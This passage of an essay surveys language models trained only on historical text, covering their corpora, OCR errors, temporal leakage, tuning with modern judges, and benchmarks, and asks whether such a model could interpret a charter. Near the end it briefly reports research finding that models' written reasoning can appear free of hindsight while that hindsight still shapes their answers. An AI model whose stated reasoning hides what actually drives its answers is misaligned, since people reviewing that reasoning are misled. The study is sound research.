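The two most fully documented models are in English. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, which was built from text published before 1931. The other, TypewriterLM, by Luo and colleagues, has a cutoff of 1913. Economic historians in Zurich and Cologne made Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoffs. TimeCapsuleLLM is the Victorian model whose output described a computer as a diseased lung. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a more recent release, from October 2026, of three small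 Polish models trained on print from 1800 to 1918.

| Model | Period of the text | Weights | Size of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 16 billion words |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1800–1918 | up to 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens |
| Talkie-1930 | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | up to cutoffs between 1913 and 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |

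Talkie's builders said in April 2026 that they were training a much stronger, GPT-3-level successor and hoped to release it that summer. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still counted the 13-billion-parameter version among the largest models of its kind.

### Finding the text

Builders mostly use what libraries have already scanned. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books that Google began scanning at Harvard's library in 2006. Zittrain (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, reports that the public-domain part of that collection contains 983,004 volumes and 242 billion tokens. Luo and colleagues kept the well-scanned volumes from their period. They added smaller collections for variety, but parliamentary debates make up only 0.36% of the total and trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, only 0.07%. In TimeCapsuleLLM's collection, by contrast,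 37% of the documents are parliamentary or legal.

That difference would matter to anyone interpreting a charter. The public meaning of "confined" depends on whether the competent reader is a lawyer or a layperson, and the mix of training text partly determines which of the two a model resembles. Builders seldom choose the mix with this question in mind, and Luo and colleagues did not study how the mix affects their model.

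Copyright law and technical problems also affect which texts go into the training data. Talkie's includes newspapers, patents, scientific journals and case law as well as books, and it stops at 1930 because that is the current cutoff for the US public domain. Kocur had to leave out the best source of Polish periodicals, the National Library's collection, because its server rejected requests for the text in the summer of 2026. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who built Ranke-4B, reports the scholar Ahmad's argument that such models are never neutral reconstructions, because they inherit inequalities in which archives survived, who digitised them and which languages dominate.

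### Turning scans into text

Someone then has to convert the page images into text, usually with optical character recognition (OCR), in which a program identifies letters by their shapes. OCR makes a lot of mistakes on old print. In the copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* that Talkie's builders show, "the people" appears as "^he people" and "Emerald City" as "Emerald Cit4".

Levine and colleagues measured how much OCR errors reduce a model's performance. They trained some models on human transcriptions of pre-1931 texts and others on ordinary OCR of the same texts. With the same amount of computing, the models trained on OCR reached only 30% of the performance of those trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning, which finds known patterns of error and fixes or deletes them, raised the figure to 70%.

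Cleaning also removes real content. Kocur's program deleted any line of four or more words in which fewer than 55% of the words were made up of letters. This removed a lot of garbage, but also 52% of the digits in the text, so price lists, tables and dated notices became scarcer. In a sample Kocur corrected by hand, the legible passages had errors in only 0.68% of characters, but 45% of the passages were beyond correction.

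Newer transcription systems, which combine image recognition with a language model, make fewer mistakes. But Levine and colleagues found that these systems tend to insert modern facts into the old text. Such insertions are harder to spot than a garbled "^he" because they appear in fluent sentences that look like evidence from the period. Levine and colleagues are developing what they call a vintage OCR system and plan to use it to retranscribe Talkie's whole collection.

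### How later material gets in

Temporal leakage occurs when later knowledge, wording or attitudes enter a model that is supposed to stop at an earlier date. For example, when asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and which important laws he had signed, Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three measures from the New Deal, his programme against the Depression. It misdated two of them to 1935 (Congress passed both in 1933), but nobody writing in 1930 could have named any of the three. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

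Levine and colleagues had tried to prevent this leakage with a classifier that used telltale sequences of words to accept or reject whole documents. They attribute such leaks in general to modern documents with a wrong date in the catalogue and to old ones with a later introduction or footnotes. With the second kind, a whole-document filter must either discard a genuine old book or keep the modern additions.

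Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, donors' names, catalogue numbers and web addresses, but still found leaks. They traced two of them to catalogue dates. A book is catalogued under the year it was printed, but a volume of a journal or official series may be catalogued under the year the series began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* started in 1882, so a volume that mentions the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 was dated 1882. The same error let in a volume of the journal of the House of Representatives, which started in 1789, that discusses Martin Luther King, and the first version of TypewriterLM could explain what the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had done.

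Kocur's audit shows how much work it takes to do better. It first checked which words could safely be used to detect later text, then searched every document for those that should not occur before 1919. "Hitler" and "Gestapo" passed the check, but several obvious candidates failed. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, and "Polish people's republic" was a slogan of 1905–07, decades before the communist state of that name. Years mentioned in the text were less reliable signs. An encyclopedia's "1989" was a misread 1289, and a 1908 newspaper printed "1968" as the end date of a loan.

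Word searches can't catch a modern book that avoids modern words, so Kocur also checked where nearly 4,000 of the documents had come from. Thirteen were scans from a lending collection of modern editions still in copyright, and the catalogue's date field had flagged none of them. Even after these checks, text later than 1918 from one of the two sources, a library of transcribed literary works, makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the whole collection. Much of it is recent translations of old books, a subtle leak because a modern translator chose the words used to tell an old story.

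All these methods look for names, dates and vocabulary. Luo and colleagues concede that later social values may also have entered their model, and that these are hard to detect because someone has to elicit particular answers and judge them. For an interpreter this would be the more serious leak. Suppose a model with a 1913 cutoff gives an answer calling it an outrage to lock up a striking miner without a hearing. The model might have learned that view from a radical newspaper of 1912 or from a misdated volume of the 1960s, and a reader could not tell which from the answer.

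### From clean text to a predictor

Before training, builders need a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Both TypewriterLM and TimeCapsuleLLM use byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single characters (or bytes), finds the pair that most often appears side by side in the training text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which is 32,000 tokens for both models. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several.

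A tokenizer built from modern text would split the Victorian spelling "connexion" into "con", "nex" and "ion". Grigorian and Yaghoobian found that a tokenizer built from their own collection reduced this splitting by 8% to 10%. This probably matters more for efficiency than for leakage, since a list of word fragments contains few facts.

Pretraining then works as it does for any language model, except that the supply of text from the period is limited. Kocur follows a rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 that a given amount of computing produces the best model with about 20 tokens of text per weight. By this rule, Talkie's 13 billion weights need 260 billion tokens, which is what it had. TypewriterLM's 7.24 billion weights need about 145 billion, but its collection has 54 billion. Luo and colleagues therefore ran through the whole collection about 2.6 times, for a total of 140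 billion tokens, though repeated text helps less than new text would.

The resulting models are weak by current standards. HellaSwag, a common test, asks a model to pick the right continuation of an everyday scene from four options, so guessing scores 25%. Luo and colleagues report 36.1% for TypewriterLM and 49.8% for Talkie. GPT-2 XL, a general model from 2019 with about an eighth of Talkie's weights, scored 48.8%. The test's modern wording may explain part of the gap.

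For a more informative comparison, Levine and colleagues built a modern twin of Talkie with the same design and amount of computing, but trained it on text from today's web. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and arithmetic, but worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved that gap. The team suspects that bad transcription and a different range of subjects explain much of the rest.

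### Teaching the model to answer

A language model trained on old books has no examples of conversations with a chatbot in its training data. Training it on modern sample conversations would supply them, but would also introduce modern facts and manners. Levine and colleagues instead first trained Talkie on pairs of requests and replies made from reference works of the period. They used letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and etiquette guides because a program can convert their regular layout into such pairs.

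The builders used present-day models for the next two stages. They gave Talkie invented requests, such as to summarise a document, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies. They then trained Talkie to make the replies that Claude judged better more likely and the others less likely. Claude's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they had Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with Talkie, and trained Talkie further on a selection of them.

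Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the judging stage shaped Talkie's behaviour in anachronistic ways. An earlier version with 7 billion weights came out of it answering in numbered lists, like a web article. It had never been shown such an article, and had only produced many replies and learned which ones a judge from 2026 liked. The same process could just as easily reward a modern idea of what makes an answer fair or complete, which would be harder to notice than lists. The builders hope that later period models will be good enough to act as judges.

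To keep TypewriterLM to period vocabulary at this stage, Luo and colleagues use a method called lexically grounded tuning. They build each sample answer from a passage in a document written before 1913, using only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. A program checks each answer against these rules, allowing for word endings and scanning errors, and discards those that fail.

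If a household manual says, "Boil the linen for an hour with soda," the answer "Boil the linen with soda for an hour" would pass. "Disinfect the linen by boiling" would fail because "disinfect" is not in the passage, even though people in 1913 knew the word.

The first set of examples made this way had 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. Claude Opus wrote questions to fit existing answers, and people checked them for knowledge from after the period. Luo and colleagues also added 30 longer dialogues, half of them from parliamentary debates with the speeches kept word for word. To get a larger set, they trained the period model on the first 1,000 pairs to write questions, then applied it to many more grounded answers. Another model filtered out the incoherent pairs, leaving 287,860.

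This blocks modern words more thoroughly than telling a modern model to write in an old style. Modern judgement still gets in, because present-day models ranked the answers in the smaller set and filtered the larger one. Old words can also express new attitudes. Every word in "a wife owes her husband no obedience" was available in 1750. But an answer tied to a single passage leaves much less room for new attitudes than one that Claude composes freely. The restriction appears to reduce ability only modestly. The tuned versions of TypewriterLM followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, a smaller period model whose builder had used unrestricted answers from modern models.

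### Testing whether the cutoff held

Luo and colleagues built a test called HISTORY-EVENT to find out what had leaked. It checks a model in two ways, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 taken from Wikipedia's timelines.

The first check measures how well the model predicts a one-line description of an event followed by its year. The score is in bits per byte, and a higher score means a worse prediction. If no text from after the cutoff has leaked into the training data, the score should rise for later events. TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 bits per byte for events up to its cutoff and 1.604 for later ones. For a 100-byte description, the difference is about 37 bits, so the model gave a typical later description a probability more than a hundred billion times lower than an earlier one of the same length. The score for Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed roughly level across the decades. Part of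 TypewriterLM's rise may come from the year alone, though, because the digits "1964" are rare in old print whatever they refer to.

An average like this could also hide a few well-known leaks, so in the second check the researchers named an event and asked the model what happened and when. They dropped every description that gave away a year, then kept the 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could identify correctly. Gemini also marked the period models' answers. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and some correct detail that was not in the question. The relaxed standard required only the detail.

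Talkie met the relaxed standard for 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, and the version of TypewriterLM with the larger tuning set met it for 0.6%. On the strict standard the figures were zero and 0.1%. These figures mean little without the rates for events before the cutoff, which the models were supposed to learn. Talkie met the strict standard for 34.5% of those earlier events, but TypewriterLM met it for only 6.2%. If TypewriterLM's collection had covered later events as fully as earlier ones, we might expect about 72 strict successes among the 1,168 later events, but it had about one. This is good evidence that the leak is small, although a test of recall will also miss most of what leaked if the model can recall little of its training text.

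Talkie's score of zero is harder to accept at face value, because Levine and colleagues had already published an answer about Roosevelt in which Talkie explained the New Deal and dated it to 1933. That answer came from an earlier run of the HISTORY-EVENT test and does not appear in the final scores. A model can have learned a fact from after its period and still fail to produce it for one wording of a question, so a score of zero shows only that these questions did not elicit any such facts.

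Tracing a leak to its source also requires the training text. Luo and colleagues could find the misdated volumes because they had the whole collection to search. Talkie's builders released its weights for anyone to use, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted at the time that they had not released the training text. Like Talkie's users, a settlement that carried only the weights could notice that the interpreter's reading of "person" was strange but could not find out where that reading came from.

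### When founders freeze their own era

Founders who build a model of their own day don't have to check for misdated volumes or other leaks from the future, because no later text exists yet. Most of their text will be digital from the start, so it won't contain scanning errors. Levine and colleagues estimate that their team could collect well over a trillion tokens of old English-language text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, and founders today could begin with several times that amount. Period models therefore understate how capable a frozen interpreter would be. When a period model gives a foolish answer, the cause may be bad scans or too little text rather than the fact that it is frozen.

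A smaller problem with dates is that a model contains less information about its final year than about earlier ones, because training takes months and people continue to write about an event for years after it. Luo and colleagues note that even a modern model's effective cutoff can differ from its stated one. For the settlement, the model would have the least information about the months just before departure, when the founders were arguing over the charter. They could delay the end of training until the debate was over, or send along documents from the debate for the model to read.

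The larger difficulty is that a cutoff sets only the latest date of the training text. Talkie, for example, did not learn from texts of 1930 alone, as noted in an essay summarised by Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026). TypewriterLM's text begins in 1700 and comes mostly from the nineteenth century, and its definitions of words mix different decades. It described a "train" as carriages behind a locomotive but a "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses. For "matches", it gave a sense related to competition and left out the kind that people strike. *Chronologic* draws on work by the historian Benjamin Breen to make a similar point, that training a model on nineteenth-century text doesn't necessarily give it one coherent historical point of view.

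The founders' text would have the same mixture, since anything that includes the web includes Shakespeare, old law reports and Victorian novels. In those novels, "confined", when said of a woman, usually means giving birth. A capable model will distinguish this from imprisonment by the surrounding words. "Person" is harder, because old judgments that denied married women or slaves the standing of full persons use the word in much the same kind of sentence as modern judgments do. A model has to infer from other clues which of these judgments its own era had rejected.

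Founders could help by attaching a date to every document before training. Kocur cites Dhingra and colleagues (2022), who did something similar so that users could ask for a fact as of a particular year. Settlers could then ask what "person" meant in the decade when the founders adopted the charter. Most old books have known dates, so this would take little work, but it would not deal with a web page that quotes Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, without saying so.

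Machine-written text poses a different problem for founders than for Talkie's builders. Claude's influence on Talkie counts as contamination because there was no Claude in 1930. In the founders' world, language models draft contracts and school lessons, and people pick up expressions from them. Removing all machine-written text would therefore produce a model of a society that never existed, but keeping all of it would give a handful of companies great influence over what the founders' words seem to mean. Levine and colleagues point out that modern models are closely related because they all learned from the web, either directly or through one another's output. Founders with spare computing power could train a second interpreter only on text from before chatbots were common, then examine any passages the two interpreters read differently.

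Someone also has to choose the tuning examples, and that choice already involves interpretation. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), which concerns models for economic research, tried to automate it by having GPT-5-nano, a small modern model, read every example and keep only those it classed as "timeless". The instructions gave "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as a timeless statement, on the grounds that it is a historical fact about technology. But React 18 is a piece of web software from 2022, so that sentence would give a model with an earlier cutoff information from after its cutoff. The definition of timeless was reasonable but wrong for this purpose. Founders who asked for examples free of political opinion would be relying on a similar definition, which would probably let through whatever everyone around them took for granted.

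Builders of period models disagree about how far to correct a model's output. TimeCapsuleLLM associates "progress" with "empire" and "conquest", and Grigorian and Yaghoobian refused to train this out of it because that would falsify the record. Luo and colleagues plan to add guardrails to later versions of TypewriterLM to limit harmful output. For a historian, the first policy is clearly better. Founders have a harder choice, since they might be ashamed of attitudes common in their era's writing and want the charter read without them. If the model were tuned to leave those attitudes out, the settlers would get an interpretation based on what the founders wished they had meant.

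The effect would be strongest on questions the charter leaves open. If the people who grade the model's answers prefer confident ones, the finished interpreter will tend to give a definite answer on whether the clause on confinement covers the paused copy, when the accurate answer is that the founders had no view. If the graders reward balance, it may present two sides to the case of a settler locked in a storeroom, where the founders would have seen only one. Each grader makes a small decision about how much the charter settles, and the settlers will take the combined result to be what the text means.

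Founders could make these decisions openly by writing a few hundred example readings, some ending in "the charter does not say", and adopting them by vote together with the charter. They might also borrow the rule behind lexically grounded tuning and tie each reading to a passage from their own debates. The purpose would then be to give the settlers a source they could look up and dispute, rather than to prevent leakage.

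## How faithfully period models speak for their period

A model can contain nothing from after its cutoff and still misrepresent its period. The test that Luo and colleagues built will detect a 1913 model that contains information about 1964, but a model could pass it without ever producing a sentence that anyone in 1913 would have written. The argument for a frozen interpreter assumes that a model of the founders' era reflects the context behind their words, and a lack of information about later events doesn't establish that.

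### Imitating an old book

The simplest way to produce text in the style of a past period would be to ask a modern model to imitate it. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tried this in 2025 with books published between 1905 and 1914. They gave GPT-4o, then a leading model, a paragraph from one of these books with its date, and told it to continue in the same style. One paragraph discussed early film and the use of cold light in photography. GPT-4o wrote that cold light "has revolutionized" the field, then added a concern about disturbing wildlife.

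The researchers judged the continuations by training a smaller program to estimate when a passage was published. It dated GPT-4o's continuations most often to the twenty-first century. They compared these estimates with those for the real books using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence was 0.310 when GPT-4o saw one example of period prose and 0.350 when it saw twenty, so extra examples didn't help. GPT-1914, a period model with only 774 million weights, had a divergence of 0.006, although its prose made less sense.

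Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, worked much better. After about 2,000 examples from the period, a small modern model scored 0.002. But a program that estimates dates probably relies on coarse clues of style, so the researchers also chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. For example, Alsace was then part of Germany, and writers often explained the disease beri-beri as a fungal infection. One author in 1913 imagined a colourful sunrise on the moon, since nobody had yet seen a photograph of a world without air. The researchers wrote a question for each passage and had the modern models answer it, with and without fine-tuning.

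Three experts tried to judge whether each answer was plausible for 1914 and found this very difficult. They had to decide, for example, how ethnocentric an answer should be. The researchers therefore showed other experts four answers to the same question and asked them to pick the one from a real source. A perfect imitation would have been chosen as often as the real passage, but the experts chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, and the two untuned models' answers 10% and 4%.

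Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tentatively concluded that a reliable model of the past might have to be trained on period text from the start. That would support the case for a frozen interpreter, but their next study complicates the conclusion.

### A test built from 187 old texts

In September 2026 the same three scholars and four colleagues published *Chronologic*, a set of 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. They began with a random selection of scanned books and rejected well-known authors, whose work commercial models might have memorised. They then added works from neglected points of view, including books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English books published in Bombay, Dublin, Madras, Peking and Tokyo. To check for memorisation, they removed 60 obscure names from passages and asked four models to fill them in. None of the 240 answers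 was correct.

In 359 of the questions, a model has to fill a gap in a passage, such as a missing clause or the opening sentence of a paragraph. Another 273 are generation tasks, in which it writes a short passage to suit a given writer or dialogue to suit a character. The remaining 234 test knowledge and inference, and some of these could not have been answered at the time. For example, a model answering as a 1924 radio handbook should decline to explain the advantages of the ferrite rod antenna, which did not exist until the 1940s.

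Most questions describe the person whose answer the model should give. In one, the model has to say how much Western education in India owed to the British official Thomas Macaulay, answering as Baman Das Basu, a nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu credited Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. One of the wrong answers is a passage from an 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay. Both are genuine opinions from the period, so a model can't choose between them just by favoring the one that sounds old-fashioned. Settlers would face the same difficulty if the founders had disagreed about who counted as a person.

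*Chronologic* scored models in two ways, one of which was used with open models. It measured the probability that a model gave to each token of the authentic answer and of three to seven wrong ones, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. Talkie, the model with a 1930 cutoff, came first. Its raw version chose the authentic answer for 39.5% of the gap questions, 24.9% of one main group of generation tasks, and 44.0% of the questions on knowledge and inference. Its modern twin, trained on today's web, scored 18.2%, 13.6% and 34.1%. Qwen 2.5 72B, a modern model with more than five times as many weights, scored even lower on gaps and generation, at 10.8% and 8.8%. Some modern models scored below random guessing because they gave wrong answers in modern wording a higher probability than authentic ones.

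Talkie's lead is real, but it still preferred a wrong answer in three out of four generation tasks. Its Brier score was also only slightly better than its twin's, at 0.1574 against 0.1627. The Brier score averages the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better.

The other method was to let models write their own answers. For 520 of the simpler questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the model's answer with the authentic one without knowing which was which, and the model passed if its answer was at least as good. The other 346 questions, including all the generation tasks, needed a graded scale. For these, Claude Sonnet 5 compared the model's answer with every authentic and wrong answer to the same question, once in each order. The team then turned wins and losses into strengths, much as chess ratings do, with the Bradley–Terry formula:

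chance that answer *i* beats answer *j* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength of *i* − strength of *j*))

Finally, they scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on the gap between its strength and the average strength of the authentic answers. They chose the scale so that an authentic answer of average strength would score 0.9.

One question has a US Army engineer in 1861 consider whether rifled guns will replace large smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. The two authentic answers had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, an average of about 2.87. GPT-4o's answer, which said both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", had a strength of −1.65. This is about 4.5 below the average, which converts to a score of 0.159. Nobody recorded the judge's reasons, but the guidance for this question warned against answers too confident that rifled guns would win, since an engineer could still doubt this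 in 1861.

These are some of the results for free answers, out of 100:

| Model | Filling gaps | Generation | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, raw version | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| Talkie-1930, conversational version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4 with wrong contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
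| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The best modern models score more than twice as high as Talkie on generation, but still well below the 90 given to authentic answers. The size of that gap depends partly on the team's decision to fix that score at 90. Their method would otherwise have scored authentic answers somewhere between 33 and 65.

The team also checked the scale against human judgement by having six readers compare 90 pairs of answers, with two readers for each pair. The two readers agreed with each other on 66.7% of the pairs, and readers agreed with the automated ranking on 68.9%. From these comparisons, the team estimated that the probability of a reader preferring the higher-scoring model's answer starts at 50% and rises by five percentage points for every ten-point gap in generation scores. If this holds for a gap as large as the one between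 Talkie and GPT-6 Astra, readers would prefer GPT-6 Astra's answer about 69% of the time.

For the wrong contexts row, the team shuffled the descriptions so that GPT-5.4 answered each question as the wrong sort of writer. Its scores fell by 6 to 14 points, with the largest drop on generation, so the model was using the descriptions and not just imitating a general old-fashioned voice. But even with the wrong descriptions, it scored 54.3 on generation, compared with 32.9 for Talkie with the right ones. Much of the score must therefore reflect general competence, such as following instructions and writing a coherent paragraph, rather than knowledge of the period.

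### Why the scorings disagree

To do well when scored by probability, a model only has to assign authentic wording a higher probability than the alternatives. It doesn't have to understand a request or plan an answer. Talkie was trained on period text, so it assigns period wording a high probability. Writing a missing clause that fits both the argument of a passage and the outlook of its author is much harder for a model of Talkie's size. A large reasoning model may not assign an 1861 sentence an especially high probability, but it can reason about what an engineer of 1861 knew and then write something suitable.

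Settlers might need a model to write answers or to assign probabilities to existing text. In the invented example of the drugged man, they measured how much the surrounding story raised the probability of the word "confined". That method works only if the model's probabilities resemble those of the founders' own writing, and scoring by probability tests whether they do. *Chronologic* makes a similar distinction, since a model that can write one good answer will not necessarily give a well-calibrated probability to a passage it is shown.

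For the paused copy, though, the interpreter has to apply the clause to a case that nobody in the founders' day wrote about, and explain its reasoning. Free generation is much closer to that task. Talkie's weak results are therefore a problem for the proposal, unless they are due to the model's size rather than the lack of later events in its training data.

The comparison can't separate these explanations, because none of the models combines GPT-6 Astra's ability with Talkie's ignorance. Some evidence suggests that size matters more. On generation, the conversational Talkie beat both GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B, which scored 20.2. The period text also gave Talkie an advantage over its modern twin, which had the same size and amount of training, though the team compared these two only by probability. In any case, founders would freeze a far stronger model than Talkie.

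Conversational training may also weaken a period model. When the team scored both versions of Talkie by probability, the raw version chose the right answer to 44.0% of the knowledge and inference questions, and the conversational version to 25.1%. The training seems to have made Talkie worse at recognising right answers, even though it made the model better at writing them, which is another reason to store the raw version as well.

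The modern models' mistakes would also matter to an interpreter. *Chronologic* found that these models exaggerate whatever sets the past apart from the present. They give characters in nineteenth-century dialogue too many "thees" and "thous" and make women too pious. A model from the settlers' own time might exaggerate the founders' differences in the same way. If later people found it quaint that the founders thought of persons as having bodies, the model might present that habit of thought as a firm doctrine.

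Some errors are hard to notice because they use only words that existed in the period. An 1888 medical textbook has this sentence about the circulation of blood: "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke". A modern model wrote instead that the "primary driver" was the heart's contraction and relaxation. "Real cause" implies that there is only one cause, while "primary driver" leaves room for others. A similar change in a paraphrase of the charter could turn a flat prohibition into a strong presumption, and few settlers would notice.

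### A reader who knows what came later

The modern models' success challenges the idea of freezing. Generation scores rose by 18 points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and by another 28 to GPT-5.6, in about two years, though probably no company was aiming at this. The models are also better at judging answers than at writing them. When the team showed reasoning models their own weak answers beside authentic ones, the models chose the authentic answer between 71% and 84% of the time. *Chronologic* suggests that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect more on what they are doing, rather than from models kept ignorant of later events.

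The settlers might then do better giving the founders' papers to the best model of their own time. It would be far more capable than any model the founders could have stored, and it would know how the founders' world differed from later ones, which nobody at the founding could know. A historian among the settlers would notice at once that the founders assumed a person could be in only one place at a time, because she lives among people who can be in several.

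Hans-Georg Gadamer held that readers can never fully leave their own time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer* calls him the decisive figure in twentieth-century hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. He used the word "horizon" for everything a person can see from where they stand. To understand an old text, he argued, readers have to widen their own horizon until it includes the writer's, a process he called a fusion of horizons. In *Truth and Method* (1960), he compared this to translation. A translator must preserve the meaning of what someone said but also make it valid in a new language world, so every translation is also an interpretation.

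Gadamer didn't see a reader's preconceptions simply as obstacles. He thought the harmful ones were those the reader is unaware of, and wrote of a "tyranny of hidden prejudices" that makes us deaf to what a text says. He also thought the demand to overcome all prejudice was itself a prejudice.

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens pointed out in 2025 that no authentic conversation exists between a person of 1914 and a questioner from the twenty-first century, so anyone who builds a model to hold one must trade some authenticity for fluency. *Chronologic* goes further and argues that historical models have to lose some of their purity to be able to talk to us. On this view, a frozen interpreter would not keep past and present apart, because its builders would already have partly brought them together when they taught it to answer questions.

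*The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* recounts the American critic E. D. Hirsch's objection that Gadamer's position allows arbitrary readings. In the dispute over the paused copy, for example, the copy's advocate could say that a sympathetic modern reading extends "confined" to anyone put out of action, and the operator's advocate could deny it. Both would claim to have brought the founders' horizon together with their own. Gadamer denied that a method modelled on the sciences could decide such questions, but settlers have to decide them and would like evidence that doesn't depend on what they already believe. A frozen model might provide some, even if its readings were worse on average than an informed model's.

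### Setting hindsight aside

An informed reader also has to keep out later knowledge that doesn't belong in a reading. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told modern models to answer as if their knowledge stopped at an earlier date. This worked about 82.5% of the time on plain facts and 70.0% on words whose meaning had changed, but only 19.2% when later knowledge affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to stop at 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, but models tended to answer 2021, when the Games took place after the pandemic delayed them.

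Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions, with success rates between 48% and 72%. They had no such advantage on changed meanings, which matter more for reading a charter. The scoring behind the 70% was also generous, because Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the model's definition moved at all towards the older sense.

Better prompts help with some of this. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates before answering. They tested one model on 900 wars, battles and other events that it could date correctly. They set the cutoff at the year of the event or earlier and asked whether the event had ever happened. The extra steps raised the rate of correct denials from 72.0% to 89.5%. Since the model could date every event, its errors came from failing to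 suppress its knowledge of the event. On questions about changed meanings, the same method succeeded only about 70% of the time.

Settlers also can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal hindsight. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that when models answered forecasting questions about events they already knew of, their reasoning could look free of later knowledge even though that knowledge had influenced their answers.

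However, the effect may often be small. In *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026), six families of models used old Central European documents to rate the climate on a seven-point scale. They tended to make the past too warm, but the trend across centuries accounted for only about 1% to 5% of the variation in their errors. Broader tests of historical skill give conflicting results. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) examines five and contrasts expert-level scores on leading tests with dramatic failures of historical reasoning on others.

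### What the informed reader needs

A defender of freezing could reply that modern models represent the nineteenth century well only because so much of its writing survives, along with a great deal of later scholarship about it. Without those sources, a later reader would have nothing to learn from. *Chronologic* provides some evidence for this. In that study, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small modern model, received further training on just 119 volumes from 1875 to 1924. Its success at filling gaps, scored by probability, rose from 8.6% to 36.2%, close to Talkie's 39.5%. Period text evidently makes a large difference, but a modern model can benefit from a fairly small amount of it.

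The reply is weaker than it seems, because a settlement that can preserve a model can usually preserve its training text. TypewriterLM's 54 billion training tokens take up a little over 200 gigabytes at about four bytes per token, and its weights take up about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Both would fit on one ordinary drive. Settlers are more likely to lack the text because nobody gave it to them, as happened to Talkie's users, than because they couldn't store it.

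Scholarship is harder to take along. Modern models learned from generations of historians, editors and dictionary-makers who had studied the nineteenth century, and people today can still read its English without much trouble. None of the texts in *Chronologic* is more than two centuries old. The settlers will be further than that from their founders, and may have had more urgent work than editing the founders' papers. If nobody kept up the study of the founders' language, a later model would have to reconstruct that language from the archive alone. GPT-6 Astra's scores are little evidence of how well it would do this.

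The judges may also have affected the results. Claude models scored the free answers, using the authentic answers and a list of reasons for rejection for each question, and modern human readers checked the scores. If modern scholars misunderstand some feature of the 1880s, GPT-6 Astra and its judges may well share the mistake, and Talkie could lose marks for getting it right. Talkie came first when the team scored models by probability, which involved no judge.

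This probably doesn't explain all of the modern models' lead. The team also trained a program on thousands of dated passages to estimate when a text was written, and scored how well each model's answers matched their intended dates. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 out of 100 and the conversational Talkie 87.7, so the modern model also led on a measure based on old books rather than another chatbot's opinion.

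### One file, many standpoints

A period model may not have a single point of view, which would weaken the best remaining argument for a frozen model, that its point of view stays the same while its readers change. For an essay in his newsletter, Res Obscura, the historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 instances of Talkie what year it was. The median answer was about 1860, seventy years before the model's cutoff. When asked who was president of the United States, Talkie might answer Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, or James Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to succeed him.

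Breen also asked 70 instances of Talkie about their age, profession and home. The answers overwhelmingly described men, a surprising number of them living in London, with professions including physician, journalist and gentleman. The wording of a request could change which period the model's writing resembled. When Breen asked for a poem and capitalised "Discoveries", Talkie produced rhymes in the style of Tennyson, while more modern phrasing produced writing typical of the 1920s. He attributes some of this to the etiquette manuals in Talkie's conversational training, which made the chat version sound more Victorian even though the raw model had good knowledge of the 1920s.

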